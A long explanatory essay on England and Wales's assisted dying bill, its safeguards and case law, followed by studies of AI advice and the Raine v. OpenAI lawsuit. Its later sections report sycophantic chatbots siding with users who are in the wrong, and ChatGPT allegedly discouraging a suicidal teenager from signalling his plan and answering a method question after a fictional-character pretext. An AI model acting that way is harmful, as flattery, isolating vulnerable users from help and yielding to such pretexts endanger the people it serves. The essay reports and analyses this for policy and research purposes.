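In Victoria, officials decide whether to grant a permit using the doctors' forms. A bill for England and Wales would instead have put almost every applicant before a panel of three professionals, who could question the applicant and anyone else before allowing an assisted death. The House of Commons approved the bill by 23 votes in June 2025, but members of the House of Lords tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and supporters accused some of those members of trying to delay the bill until time ran out. Westminster Brief's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) records that the Lords had not finished even the committee stage by April 24, 2026, the last day scheduled for the bill.

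The MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced the bill on June 17, according to *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons* (Bone, 2026). The text was almost identical, but the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on September 11, according to *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (Associated Press, 2026). Because the bill never became law, there are no figures on refusals, withdrawals or deaths under it, but judges, doctors and politicians argued in detail about how its safeguards would have worked.

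### The procedure

Suppose Walter lived in Leeds. *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* (2026), a memorandum from the Department of Health and Social Care and the Ministry of Justice, sets out the steps he would have had to take. He would first discuss assisted dying with a doctor, who would also have to cover treatment and palliative care. Doctors could raise the subject, but only with adults. Walter would then sign a first declaration in front of a co-ordinating doctor and another witness.

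The co-ordinating doctor would assess the patient, and an independent doctor would assess the patient again at least seven days later. Both would need training in capacity, coercion, domestic abuse and financial abuse. This is broader than the training Oregon's law requires and closer to that of Australian assessors. If either doctor doubted the patient's capacity, that doctor would have to refer the patient to a psychiatrist or another doctor experienced in assessing capacity.

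A commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, would then send the case to a panel of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker. The panel would have to hear from at least one of the two doctors and, barring exceptional circumstances, from Walter. If it granted a certificate, he would wait another 14 days, or 48 hours if his doctor expected him to die within a month, then sign a second declaration. The two fixed waits would total 21 days, or nine for someone close to death, plus the time the panel took.

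The co-ordinating doctor would bring the drug in person, and Walter would have to take it himself. She would check his capacity for a fifth time when she brought it. Oregon's law does not require this check.

All three panel members would have to agree to grant the certificate, and an abstention would count as a refusal. Suppose, as in the Canadian illustration, that each member independently reaches the wrong conclusion one time in ten. The panel would then wrongly approve 0.1% of the applicants it should refuse, but wrongly refuse 27% of those who qualify. Real panel members hear the same evidence and talk to each other, so their mistakes would overlap and both figures would move towards 10%.

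If the panel refused Walter, he could ask the commissioner to send his case to a second panel, but only on the ground that the decision was unlawful, irrational or unfair. His daughter could not do this if she thought the panel had wrongly approved him. She could seek judicial review, but only if she found out in time and the court accepted that she had a right to bring the case. The doctors would advise Walter to talk to his family if they thought it appropriate, but he would not have to. The government defended treating refusals and approvals differently, arguing that long legal challenges could use up the time a dying person had left.

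### A judge or a panel

The bill originally required a High Court judge's approval, but MPs replaced the judge with the panel in 2025. Kim Leadbeater, who sponsored the bill in the Commons, said the change would make the process more patient-centred. A peer who doubted this pointed to a newspaper report that Ministry of Justice officials were worried about the backlog in the family courts. Both reasons may have played a part.

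Lord Carlile, a barrister, proposed bringing back the judges in January 2026. According to Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate, he argued that a court can order people to hand over letters and medical records, hear relatives who disagree with each other, and give a reasoned judgment that a higher court can correct. He added that judges have long experience of undue influence, which he expected to be common and often financial.

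Another supporter of the amendment noticed that the clause on the panel's powers used the word "may" eight times and that nothing in it seemed to compel anyone to answer. If Walter's daughter had been moving money out of his account, a judge could order the release of the bank statements, but a panel could only ask for them. Lord Pannick, also a leading barrister, replied that if a relevant document was missing, he would expect at least one member to refuse the certificate. That would stop a doubtful death, but it could also deny Walter the certificate because his daughter did not answer.

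Pannick preferred the panel because a psychiatrist and a social worker would know things a judge does not, and because the courts were too slow for people with six months to live. Baroness Hayter did not want a dying person's request to become an adversarial case. But Baroness Butler-Sloss, who once headed the Family Division of the High Court, said judges would put these cases first and let others wait. According to The Independent's *Assisted deaths should be decided by the courts, top barrister says* (2026), the justice minister called the use of courts "challenging" but promised to find the resources if Parliament chose that option.

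The workload would have been large under either system. Sir James Munby, another former head of the Family Division, estimated that judges would need at least 34,000 hours a year, while the division's 20 judges sat for 19,000 hours across all their cases. In response, Carlile proposed adding more than 40 specialist family judges from around the country. One peer assumed 6,000 cases a year and allowed four hours per case for a judge, or three for each panel member. On those figures, a judge-only system would take 24,000 hours. Panels would take 54,000, including 18,000 from their legal members, and so would save only a quarter of the senior lawyers' time. The panel's practical advantage was that retired judges and senior barristers could do the work.

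The Medical Defence Union, which indemnifies doctors, also wanted a judge. Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026) quotes evidence in which the Union argued that no panel could give doctors the legal certainty of a judge's order. That gives doctors a good reason to prefer a court, but it has little to do with whether a court would be better than a panel at noticing that someone was afraid.

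Lord Falconer, a former Lord Chancellor who steered the bill through the Lords, supported three different systems between 2012 and 2026. A commission he chaired in 2012 proposed leaving the decision to health and social care professionals. By 2014 he thought the decision needed "the highest-quality judges" and accepted an amendment from Pannick to add a judge. In 2026 both men defended the panel, and Falconer called it "safer" than Carlile's alternative.

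A court's powers are most useful once somebody has raised a suspicion. If nobody contests an application, a judge might have no reason to order any documents. A social worker who has spent years visiting families may be more likely to notice trouble in a case that looks normal on paper. Giving the panel a court's power to demand evidence would have provided both advantages, though it would not have eased the shortage of psychiatrists and social workers.

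The Lords also disagreed about whether these conversations could take place by video. Video might hide pressure, as it could have in Mrs. B's case, but it would help people too ill to travel. Falconer promised to bring back a code or protocol that would make meeting in person the norm and list the exceptions.

### The dispute over the Mental Capacity Act

All five capacity checks would have used the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which already applies to decisions about treatment, money and care in England and Wales. Under the act, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The act has no separate test of appreciation, so a patient who insists that her gangrenous foot is merely dirty would probably be found unable to use or weigh the information.

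The act also presumes that people have capacity until someone establishes that they do not. Nobody may treat a person as incapable before taking all practicable steps to help them decide, or merely because their decision is unwise. These principles protect people with disabilities and illnesses from relatives and professionals who would otherwise make their decisions for them.

The Royal College of Psychiatrists doubted that the framework for assessing mental capacity suited a decision to die. Its lead on the bill, Annabel Price, told a Lords committee that nobody had tested the framework for this purpose and that the college was not certain all the framework's principles were compatible with such a decision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2025). The college's members would have carried out many of the difficult assessments and sat on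 every panel. Lord Shinkwin, in a speech published by Parallel Parliament in 2025, quoted the college's description of the decision as "uncharted territory". He added from his own experience of disability that extreme pain can take away the ability to think clearly.

Falconer disagreed, pointing out in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2025) that doctors already use the act when a patient with motor neurone disease asks them to remove a ventilator and will almost certainly die as a result. The Chief Medical Officer had argued for keeping the act because hospital staff could easily confuse the rules if one patient was deciding about a dangerous operation under the act and the patient in the next bed was deciding about assisted dying under a different test. The government also preferred a test that doctors and judges already understood, and the bill provided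 for training and codes of practice to go with it.

Refusing a ventilator and choosing an assisted death are comparably grave decisions, but the case for presuming capacity is weaker for an assisted death. The presumption makes doctors less likely to decide wrongly that a patient cannot refuse a ventilator, and so to keep treating her against her will. A patient who is wrongly refused an assisted death may suffer terribly, but nobody forces a treatment on him, so there is less reason to give him the benefit of the doubt, even if one test for all decisions is easier to use.

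Baroness Finlay wanted to remove the presumption of capacity and require applicants to be aware of a list of facts about their illness. Removing the presumption might have changed few results. Under the act, doctors decide on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption determines the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Changing the standard of proof would matter much more. One of the amendments in Carlile's group would have required proof of capacity beyond reasonable doubt. A doctor who was 80% sure that Walter had capacity could pass him under the act, with or without the presumption, but would have to fail him under that amendment. The presumption could still affect how thoroughly doctors assess capacity, because a doctor who starts by assuming it may ask fewer questions.

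Another amendment, listed in Parallel Parliament's record for February 2026, proposed disapplying the act's rule that a person can have capacity even if they retain the relevant information only briefly. The reason was that the bill relied on two periods of reflection. If Walter forgot the doctor's explanation within an hour, he could hardly spend a week thinking about it. But if he heard it afresh five times and gave the same answer for the same reasons each time, that would be some evidence that his wish was settled.

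Both sides accepted that capacity was not enough. Lord Sandhurst called it necessary but not sufficient, and Falconer described two separate requirements, that Walter be capable of deciding and that the decision be his own.

### When English law presumes undue influence

English courts dealt with the second hurdle long before the bill. In *Re T* (1992), a 20-year-old woman who was 34 weeks pregnant was in hospital after a road accident. Her mother was a Jehovah's Witness, though she herself was not. After spending time alone with her mother, she told staff that she did not want a blood transfusion. They led her to believe that she was unlikely to need one and did not explain that refusing might kill her. Her baby was stillborn and she became critically ill. Her father and boyfriend went to court, and a judge allowed the doctors to give her blood.

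The Court of Appeal agreed and held that her refusal did not bind the doctors, because of her condition, the poor information she had received and her mother's influence. Lord Donaldson wrote that doctors should consider whether a patient really means what she says or is "merely saying it for a quiet life". Relatives may argue with a patient, even strongly, as long as the final decision is hers. He thought doctors should pay particular attention to how tired, ill or drugged the patient was, and to her relationship with the person persuading her. A parent or spouse can be much harder to resist than a stranger, especially if the argument is religious.

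In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords explained when a court will presume undue influence. The case was a group of appeals, most of them involving wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' business debts. The person challenging the transaction must usually prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation, as giving away a house would but a small birthday present would not. If she proves both, the other party has to produce evidence that she acted freely.

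In some relationships the claimant doesn't have to prove that she trusted the other person, because the law presumes it. These include parent and young child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, but not husband and wife. She must still show that the transaction needs explaining. Marta's relationship with the man she met online is not one of them either, but seven months of messages would help her prove that she trusted him, and sending him the price of her house would need explaining.

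Independent advice can rebut the presumption. The Lords told banks to make sure that a solicitor had met the wife without her husband, explained the risks in plain language and made clear that she had a choice. But they warned that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence. A solicitor could explain every clause to Marta and leave her just as frightened that the man would face ruin by June. The weight of the advice as evidence depends on whether it gave her a real chance to say no.

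These cases are more useful to the bill as a method than as a rule, because a court could not reverse an assisted death. A presumption of undue influence might also seldom arise, since terminal cancer is usually enough to explain a wish to die. If Walter's daughter controlled his money and stood to inherit his house, a panel could still use *Etridge* as a reason to see him alone and ask more questions.

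### Pressure by another person and feeling a burden

The bill required a "clear, settled and informed wish" and a decision made voluntarily, without coercion or pressure from any other person. It did not use the term "undue influence". Carlile's amendment would have referred to "undue influence or coercion" instead, but another peer warned that this would introduce a term with its own meaning in civil law. According to the memorandum, courts give "pressure" roughly its natural meaning.

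The bill was stricter than *Etridge* in one respect, because nobody had to prove a relationship of trust before Walter's reasons came into question. Although the bill presumed that he had capacity, it did not presume that he was free from pressure, and the panel had to refuse a certificate unless it found that he met all the requirements. Anyone who used dishonesty, coercion or pressure to make him sign a declaration, or to stop him cancelling one, could have gone to prison for up to 14 years. The maximum sentence for inducing him to take the drug was life imprisonment.

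It was much harder to agree on what counts as pressure, particularly when someone worries about being a burden, as 40% of those who died in Oregon in 2025 did. If Walter's daughter had told him every Sunday that caring for him was ruining her life, an English panel could reasonably have found that she had pressured him. If she had never complained, but he knew that she had given up her job because the council would pay for only two short visits a day, nobody would have pressured him. He could then have qualified even if her lost job was his main reason.

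Critics of assisted dying consider this a serious gap. They argue that someone who wants to die because he feels like a burden is responding to poor care, money worries or contempt for dependent people, and that these can put as much pressure on him as a relative can. Making assisted dying available may itself add to the pressure. The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in 1992 that people don't normally have to justify staying alive, but once they have the option of dying, others may expect them to explain why they haven't taken it.

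Supporters reply that concern for one's family can be a good reason of one's own. Walter may have spent his whole life trying not to depend on anyone. People consider their families when they refuse treatment or move into a care home, and nobody says they have stopped deciding for themselves. If the law treated worry about being a burden as disqualifying, it would override a value that some people hold deeply.

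A ban on this motive would also be easy to evade, because applicants would soon learn not to mention it. Assessors would then lose one of their best clues that something was wrong at home. Treating the remark as a reason to investigate would make more sense. A social worker could ask Walter who had first called him a burden, whether his daughter agreed, and whether he would still want to die if a paid carer came every night. If he said he would happily live until the autumn, the panel would know that he mainly needed a carer. But the bill did not guarantee him one, and a panel that refused the certificate would have left him with the same two visits a day.

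The words "by any other person" also limited the safeguard. Belgium's law requires that a request not result from "external pressure". The British government accepted that this wording was arguably slightly wider, but considered the difference minimal. That is probably true for pressure from relatives, but "external pressure" could more easily include pressure from a machine.

### AI in the Lords debate

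UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* records that on January 30, 2026, the Lords debated an amendment providing that artificial intelligence "must not be used to carry out any functions" under the bill. The amendment's sponsor, Baroness Coffey, called it deliberately blunt. She said she wanted to prevent "a world of chatbots that removes the human element", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Baroness O'Loan and Baroness Coffey* (2026).

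Baroness Gerada, a GP, said the ban would be unworkable because her surgery already used AI for its telephones, patient records and prescribing checks, so an applicant would hardly be able to make an appointment without it. The government agreed that it might be impossible to keep AI out of one service once the whole NHS used it. Parallel Parliament also records Lord Wolfson's subtler point that AI often comes into use gradually, without anyone deciding that it should. A doctor might let software summarise her interview with Walter, then suggest follow-up questions, and eventually draft her conclusion about his capacity.

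Falconer accepted that the two doctors, the panel and the doctor who provides the drug must make their decisions themselves, but he saw no need to write this into the bill. He told the Lords that doctors and panel members who failed in their duties could go to prison for up to five years, a penalty that cannot apply to a machine. This settles who is responsible, but a doctor could still sign a conclusion she had hardly questioned. Coffey withdrew the amendment, according to Church Times' *Lords debate use of AI to medically assess terminally ill patients* (2026).

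Other peers were more concerned about AI that applicants might use before they saw a doctor. O'Loan feared "automated coercion", in which a chatbot gradually persuades someone to choose an assisted death, or a search tool ranks assisted dying above palliative care. Baroness Berridge noted that the bill dealt only with pressure from human beings. She also worried that applicants might learn online how to answer the assessors. Neither peer offered evidence of how often such things would happen.

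A company can count as a "person" in English legislation, so a lawyer might argue that the developer had pressured Walter through its chatbot. This would be hard to argue if nobody at the company had intended the pressure or even knew that he existed. The offences of inducing someone to sign a declaration or take the drug would raise the same problem.

In February 2026, Falconer proposed stricter rules on advertising. His amendment would have made it an offence for a business to publish an advertisement intended to promote an assisted dying service, or to provide an internet service that it knew, or had reason to suspect, would carry one. It included exceptions for internet companies that passed on or stored material supplied by users. These might not have covered text written by a developer's own chatbot. But a chatbot's unpaid remark that assisted dying sounded like a peaceful choice would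 probably not have counted as an advertisement. The amendment did not mention AI, and the version of the bill that returned in June left the details of the advertising ban to later regulations.

Falconer relied mainly on the conversations Walter would be required to have with doctors to counter persuasion by AI, and called them the "antidote". They might well help if a doctor saw Walter alone, asked where the idea had come from and had time to explore the answer. But a chatbot that had talked to Walter every night for months would have had far more time with him than the doctor. The bill did not require the doctors or the panel to ask whether he had been using a chatbot.

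## Studies of how AI advice changes personal decisions

The peers who worried about chatbots offered no evidence of how much AI advice affects people's decisions. Researchers have begun to measure this, but their results bear on three different claims. Suppose Marta sells her house after months of encouragement from a chatbot. The first claim is that she followed its advice. The second is that the advice was worse than what she would otherwise have relied on, such as a friend, a lawyer or her own reflection. The third and most serious is that the chatbot influenced her unduly, by pressuring her or abusing her trust. If her sister had talked her out of the sale with good reasons, Marta would also have followed advice, but nobody would call it bad advice or undue influence.

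### Decisions handed over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models do most of the reading. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a loose standard because moderate and severe are only one step apart.

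One of the study's ratings was for "action distortion potential", which arises when a user largely hands over to the AI decisions that depend on her own values, such as what to say to her husband or whether to leave him. Asking "should I send this now?" is rated mild, handing over some significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe. The study mainly measured the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or what she did afterwards.

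Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's actions. Even at the lower rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 10,000 such cases a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and 5% of those on health and wellness, had at least moderate potential to distort the user's actions, beliefs or moral judgments, compared with under 1% of those on software. The actions that users handed over to the chatbot mostly concerned personal relationships, followed by careers and money, and less often medical or legal decisions. Typically, the chatbot wrote a complete message and the user apparently sent it unchanged.

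About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. About 50 of these users had sent love interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them to write. Many immediately regretted it and felt the words were not their own.

The true number could be higher, because a user who regrets a decision such as selling her house has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. It could also be lower, because the events are rare and even a small classifier error rate can inflate the count. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless conversations, it would add 150 false cases.

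Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was much lower when a user seemed to have acted against her values, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases. A thumbs up is therefore weak evidence of good advice, since people may give it before they know how things turn out.

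The study probably would not have captured how serious Marta's case is, because it rated each conversation separately. Most of hers concern one message, one valuation or one visa form, and each might be rated mild even though together they lead to the sale of her house. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people who hand decisions to Claude would otherwise have made them alone or asked someone else.

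### How many people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular AI models. Most discussed a health, work or relationship problem of their own, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

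Of the participants who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed its suggestions, which shows how readily people report following a chatbot even when the subject is a hobby. Nobody checked whether they had done so. Someone who already meant to ask for a pay rise would also count as having followed the advice if the chatbot agreed.

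In a stricter test, researchers would ask people what they intended to do, then randomly assign which option a chatbot recommended to each person. This would be unethical for a decision about marriage but acceptable for a choice between two evening courses.

People followed advice with high or very high stakes more than 60% of the time. To measure stakes, the researchers had an AI model score each conversation's advice for how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was, then combined the scores. People seemed slightly less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, but the estimate was also compatible with no difference.

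This result is limited evidence about irreversible decisions. Most participants raised fairly minor problems, and the combined score doesn't isolate any effect of irreversibility. A six-month exercise plan takes a lot of time but is easy to abandon. Luettgau and colleagues also studied a single conversation in the general population, and avoided the intensive or crisis use described in reports of deaths linked to chatbots.

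Participants were slightly more likely to report following GPT-4o's advice when it had personal information about them (77.7%, compared with 73.6% when it did not). Marta's chatbot has far more information about her than a questionnaire could provide, so the effect might be larger for her.

Familiarity with a chatbot may affect people's willingness to take its advice more than what the chatbot knows about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Their willingness to take its advice rose slightly over that time, whether or not it had personal information about them. In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show how much of this would have happened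 without one.

People do not follow AI advice blindly, however. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice if it came with a bad justification.

### Conversations with a future self

No published trial seems to have tested whether a chatbot makes people more likely to quit a job, leave a partner or refuse treatment. Such a trial would be hard to justify, and Luettgau and colleagues considered it ethically very challenging even to vary the stakes of the advice.

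The closest available study is *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, in which Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 for a real decision they faced in the next year and the two options they were considering. Most of the decisions concerned education, careers or moving.

Some participants then spoke for at least seven minutes with one or more AI-generated versions of themselves, 30 years older and speaking in a clone of their voice. Each future self had supposedly chosen a particular option and described how life had turned out. The control group thought about the decision as they usually would. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

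| Future selves shown | Outcome | With AI | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Option B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| Both options | Switched either way | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| Both, plus a new option | Chose the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

Of the 38 people who saw a balanced display of both futures, 13 changed their minds, some in each direction, compared with four of the 37 in the control group. The shifts towards a single option were smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the researchers call them significant in their abstract. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that a one-sided display steers people, and better evidence that a balanced one gets them to reconsider. It cannot show whether those who switched chose better.

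The system suggested a new option based on the participant's goals and values. For example, it might suggest becoming a professor of bioengineering to someone who was torn between medicine and engineering but had mentioned a love of teaching. Eight of 40 people chose the new option. This is one of the clearer signs that AI might help, because they might never have thought of the option alone.

All these results depend on a small number of people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that 5.3% of the control group switched to option B in one comparison and 2.7% in another, a difference of about one person. Control participants could move on as soon as they felt ready, so the other participants may have switched partly because they spent longer thinking. The researchers asked for preferences right after the conversation and did not check later what participants did.

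The future selves were also designed to describe good outcomes, so Marta's would tell her about 30 contented years abroad with a man, even though he may not exist.

### What makes models persuasive

In other experiments, researchers have instructed AI models to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

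Models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, which shifted participants' views by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, but giving models personal information about the participant added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, more than a third of the original effect remained.

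In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

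Giving people information raised signing by 16 points, the smallest increase among the eight strategies. Helping people plan how to act raised it by 21 points, and building up from small commitments did almost as well. The increases came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

This fits Marta's situation better than the research on opinions does, because she already wants to go. Even if a chatbot never convinced her that the man was genuine, it could still help her arrange the valuation, fill in the visa form and set a date. Ullmann-Margalit thought people drift into large decisions through small steps like these.

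However, signing a petition takes almost no effort, and participants in the first experiment gave only eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed how participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They made the decision after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. Each group had about 150 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. An adviser who discusses a decision may also have less influence than one instructed to persuade.

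AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the human persuaders included elite debaters. They had to type each message during the conversation, so some of the AI's advantage may have come from speed. Most of this research concerns politics, a limitation that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also identifies, and people may give up an opinion on electoral reform far more easily than they would end a marriage.

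### AI advice compared with the alternatives

The AI advice people follow may be better or worse than what they would get elsewhere, and the best evidence that it can be worse comes from research on sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

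In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some used a version that approved of their actions, and others used one that disapproved. Those who used the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which people read advice about invented conflicts. Telling participants that a human had written the advice did not change its effect on their judgment.

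The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the gap may exist partly because disapproval made people more apologetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026) included one in a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. This weakens the case that flattery distorts people's view of a conflict, but it does not refute Cheng and colleagues, who measured different things.

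Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 people over three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot had stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used a neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. When another 500 people tried three styles of chatbot, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

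Less willingness to make amends is not always bad. A woman whose husband hits her may need to hear that she has done nothing wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude sometimes called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. But a chatbot usually hears only one side, so such advice could be right for one user and disastrous for another who gave the same account.

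On ordinary questions, AI advice compares well with what people find online. In *When AI Gives Advice*, a pair of 2025 studies with 210 participants, experts compared AI advice with the most popular answers on Reddit. They ranked the AI advice higher overall and rated it warmer and more effective. These results are compatible with the research on sycophancy, because a chatbot can answer most questions better than Reddit and still side too readily with users who are in the wrong.

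The British advice trial found neither lasting harm nor lasting benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but two to three weeks later the two groups did not differ. People whose chatbot had personal information about them were doing slightly better than those whose chatbot had none. Nobody was assigned to a human adviser, so the trial cannot show whether a friend would have helped more.

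The trial also had a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies. It replaced 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants.

Real health conversations look riskier. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers users in four countries of the Global South and rates between 20.6% and 26.3% of their health conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. The difference is partly due to method, since one unsafe message made the whole conversation count as high-risk. The user's circumstances also mattered. In one Nigerian case, advice to eat common healthy foods got the best possible safety score by itself and the worst once the user's health history was considered. A doctor who knew the patient might have avoided that mistake, but some of these users may not have had a doctor to ask.

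A chatbot may also be better than having nobody to talk to. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt happier after discussing emotional topics with a chatbot than after writing about them in a journal. Marta probably also feels better after talking to a chatbot at two in the morning, but that does not mean she is making a better decision about the house.

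The evidence gives reason for concern about people who are wrong about their situation and want someone to agree with them, but it does not support the claim that AI advice is generally worse than the alternative. Many of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may flatter users more or less.

### Trust and undue influence

The claim of undue influence has the least evidence. English courts look for a relationship of trust and a transaction that needs explaining, and some of the research concerns trust. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and often described it as objective, even when it only repeated their own views. A few Claude users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. But trust alone is not undue influence, since people also trust good doctors.

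None of these studies was designed to measure pressure on people seeking personal advice. In the Claude conversations, users mostly asked for instructions and accepted them, and the chatbot gave direct commands less often than it wrote scripts or made choices for them. These cases look different from *Re T*, in which a mother's influence helped lead her daughter to refuse a blood transfusion. They could still involve undue influence, since a very dependent person may be swayed without commands.

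Flattery also fits poorly with the legal idea of undue influence, which normally involves replacing a person's wishes with someone else's. A flattering chatbot makes a person more certain of what she already wants. Her decision may still be her own, but she has not heard the objections that might have changed it, and that can do as much damage as undue influence.

The case would be stronger if someone had secretly given the chatbot a goal that the user did not share. The persuasion experiments show that a model can pursue such a goal successfully, sometimes with false claims, but not that companies do this to people who ask for personal advice. Companies benefit from keeping users, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot. That gives a company a reason to keep Marta talking, but no obvious reason to want her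 to sell her house.

The man Marta met online may have such a reason. If he is deceiving her, the chatbot could be strengthening his influence by helping her answer his messages and agreeing that her sister is hostile, without anyone at the company intending it. A survey or a seven-minute experiment would not detect this. Someone would have to read all seven months of Marta's conversations to see whether the chatbot had ever suggested that she call her sister.

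## Lawsuits and laws on chatbots and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents then found thousands of exchanges with ChatGPT on his devices, and sued its developer, OpenAI, that August. Lawyers in the case have gone through months of his conversations with the chatbot. *Raine v. OpenAI* is now one of 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco that blame ChatGPT for deaths and other harm. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

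### Adam Raine's conversations

The parents' *First Amended Complaint* quotes many of the messages, but the parents' side selected them, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework, and he also asked it about universities and the rules for learner drivers. Late that autumn he told it that he was lonely and anxious and felt no happiness. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible, and ChatGPT replied sympathetically that many anxious people take comfort in such thoughts.

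Over the next few months, Adam asked about methods. ChatGPT allegedly gave detailed answers, sometimes with crisis resources. In March and early April he told it about four suicide attempts within two weeks. He also wrote that nobody else knew about them.

On March 27, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was wise not to open up to her for now. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

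If the quotation is fair, this exchange comes closer to undue influence than anything in the studies of AI advice. Adam had thought of a way to get someone to intervene, and the chatbot advised him against it. That advice could cut him off from help even if the chatbot had no intentions at all.

The day before he died, ChatGPT allegedly offered to help him write a letter to his parents. In his last conversation with it, he sent a photograph of his preparations and asked whether they would work. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT answered the technical question and added that he could talk about whatever was behind it.

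### Detection without a response

OpenAI's moderation software scored Adam's messages and images for signs of self-harm. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that he was 16. No flag stopped a conversation, and the parents allege that OpenAI could have sent flagged messages to a human reviewer but chose not to.

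The last photograph scored 0% for self-harm risk. Software that examines only the picture may rate it as harmless, even if it would alarm anyone who had read the previous months of conversation.

When Adam asked one question about a method, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave him crisis resources, but it answered after he said he was asking for a fictional character. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had already suggested this explanation by offering to help if he was asking for a story.

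The parents also point out that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since telling someone to call a suicide hotline would add to the count.

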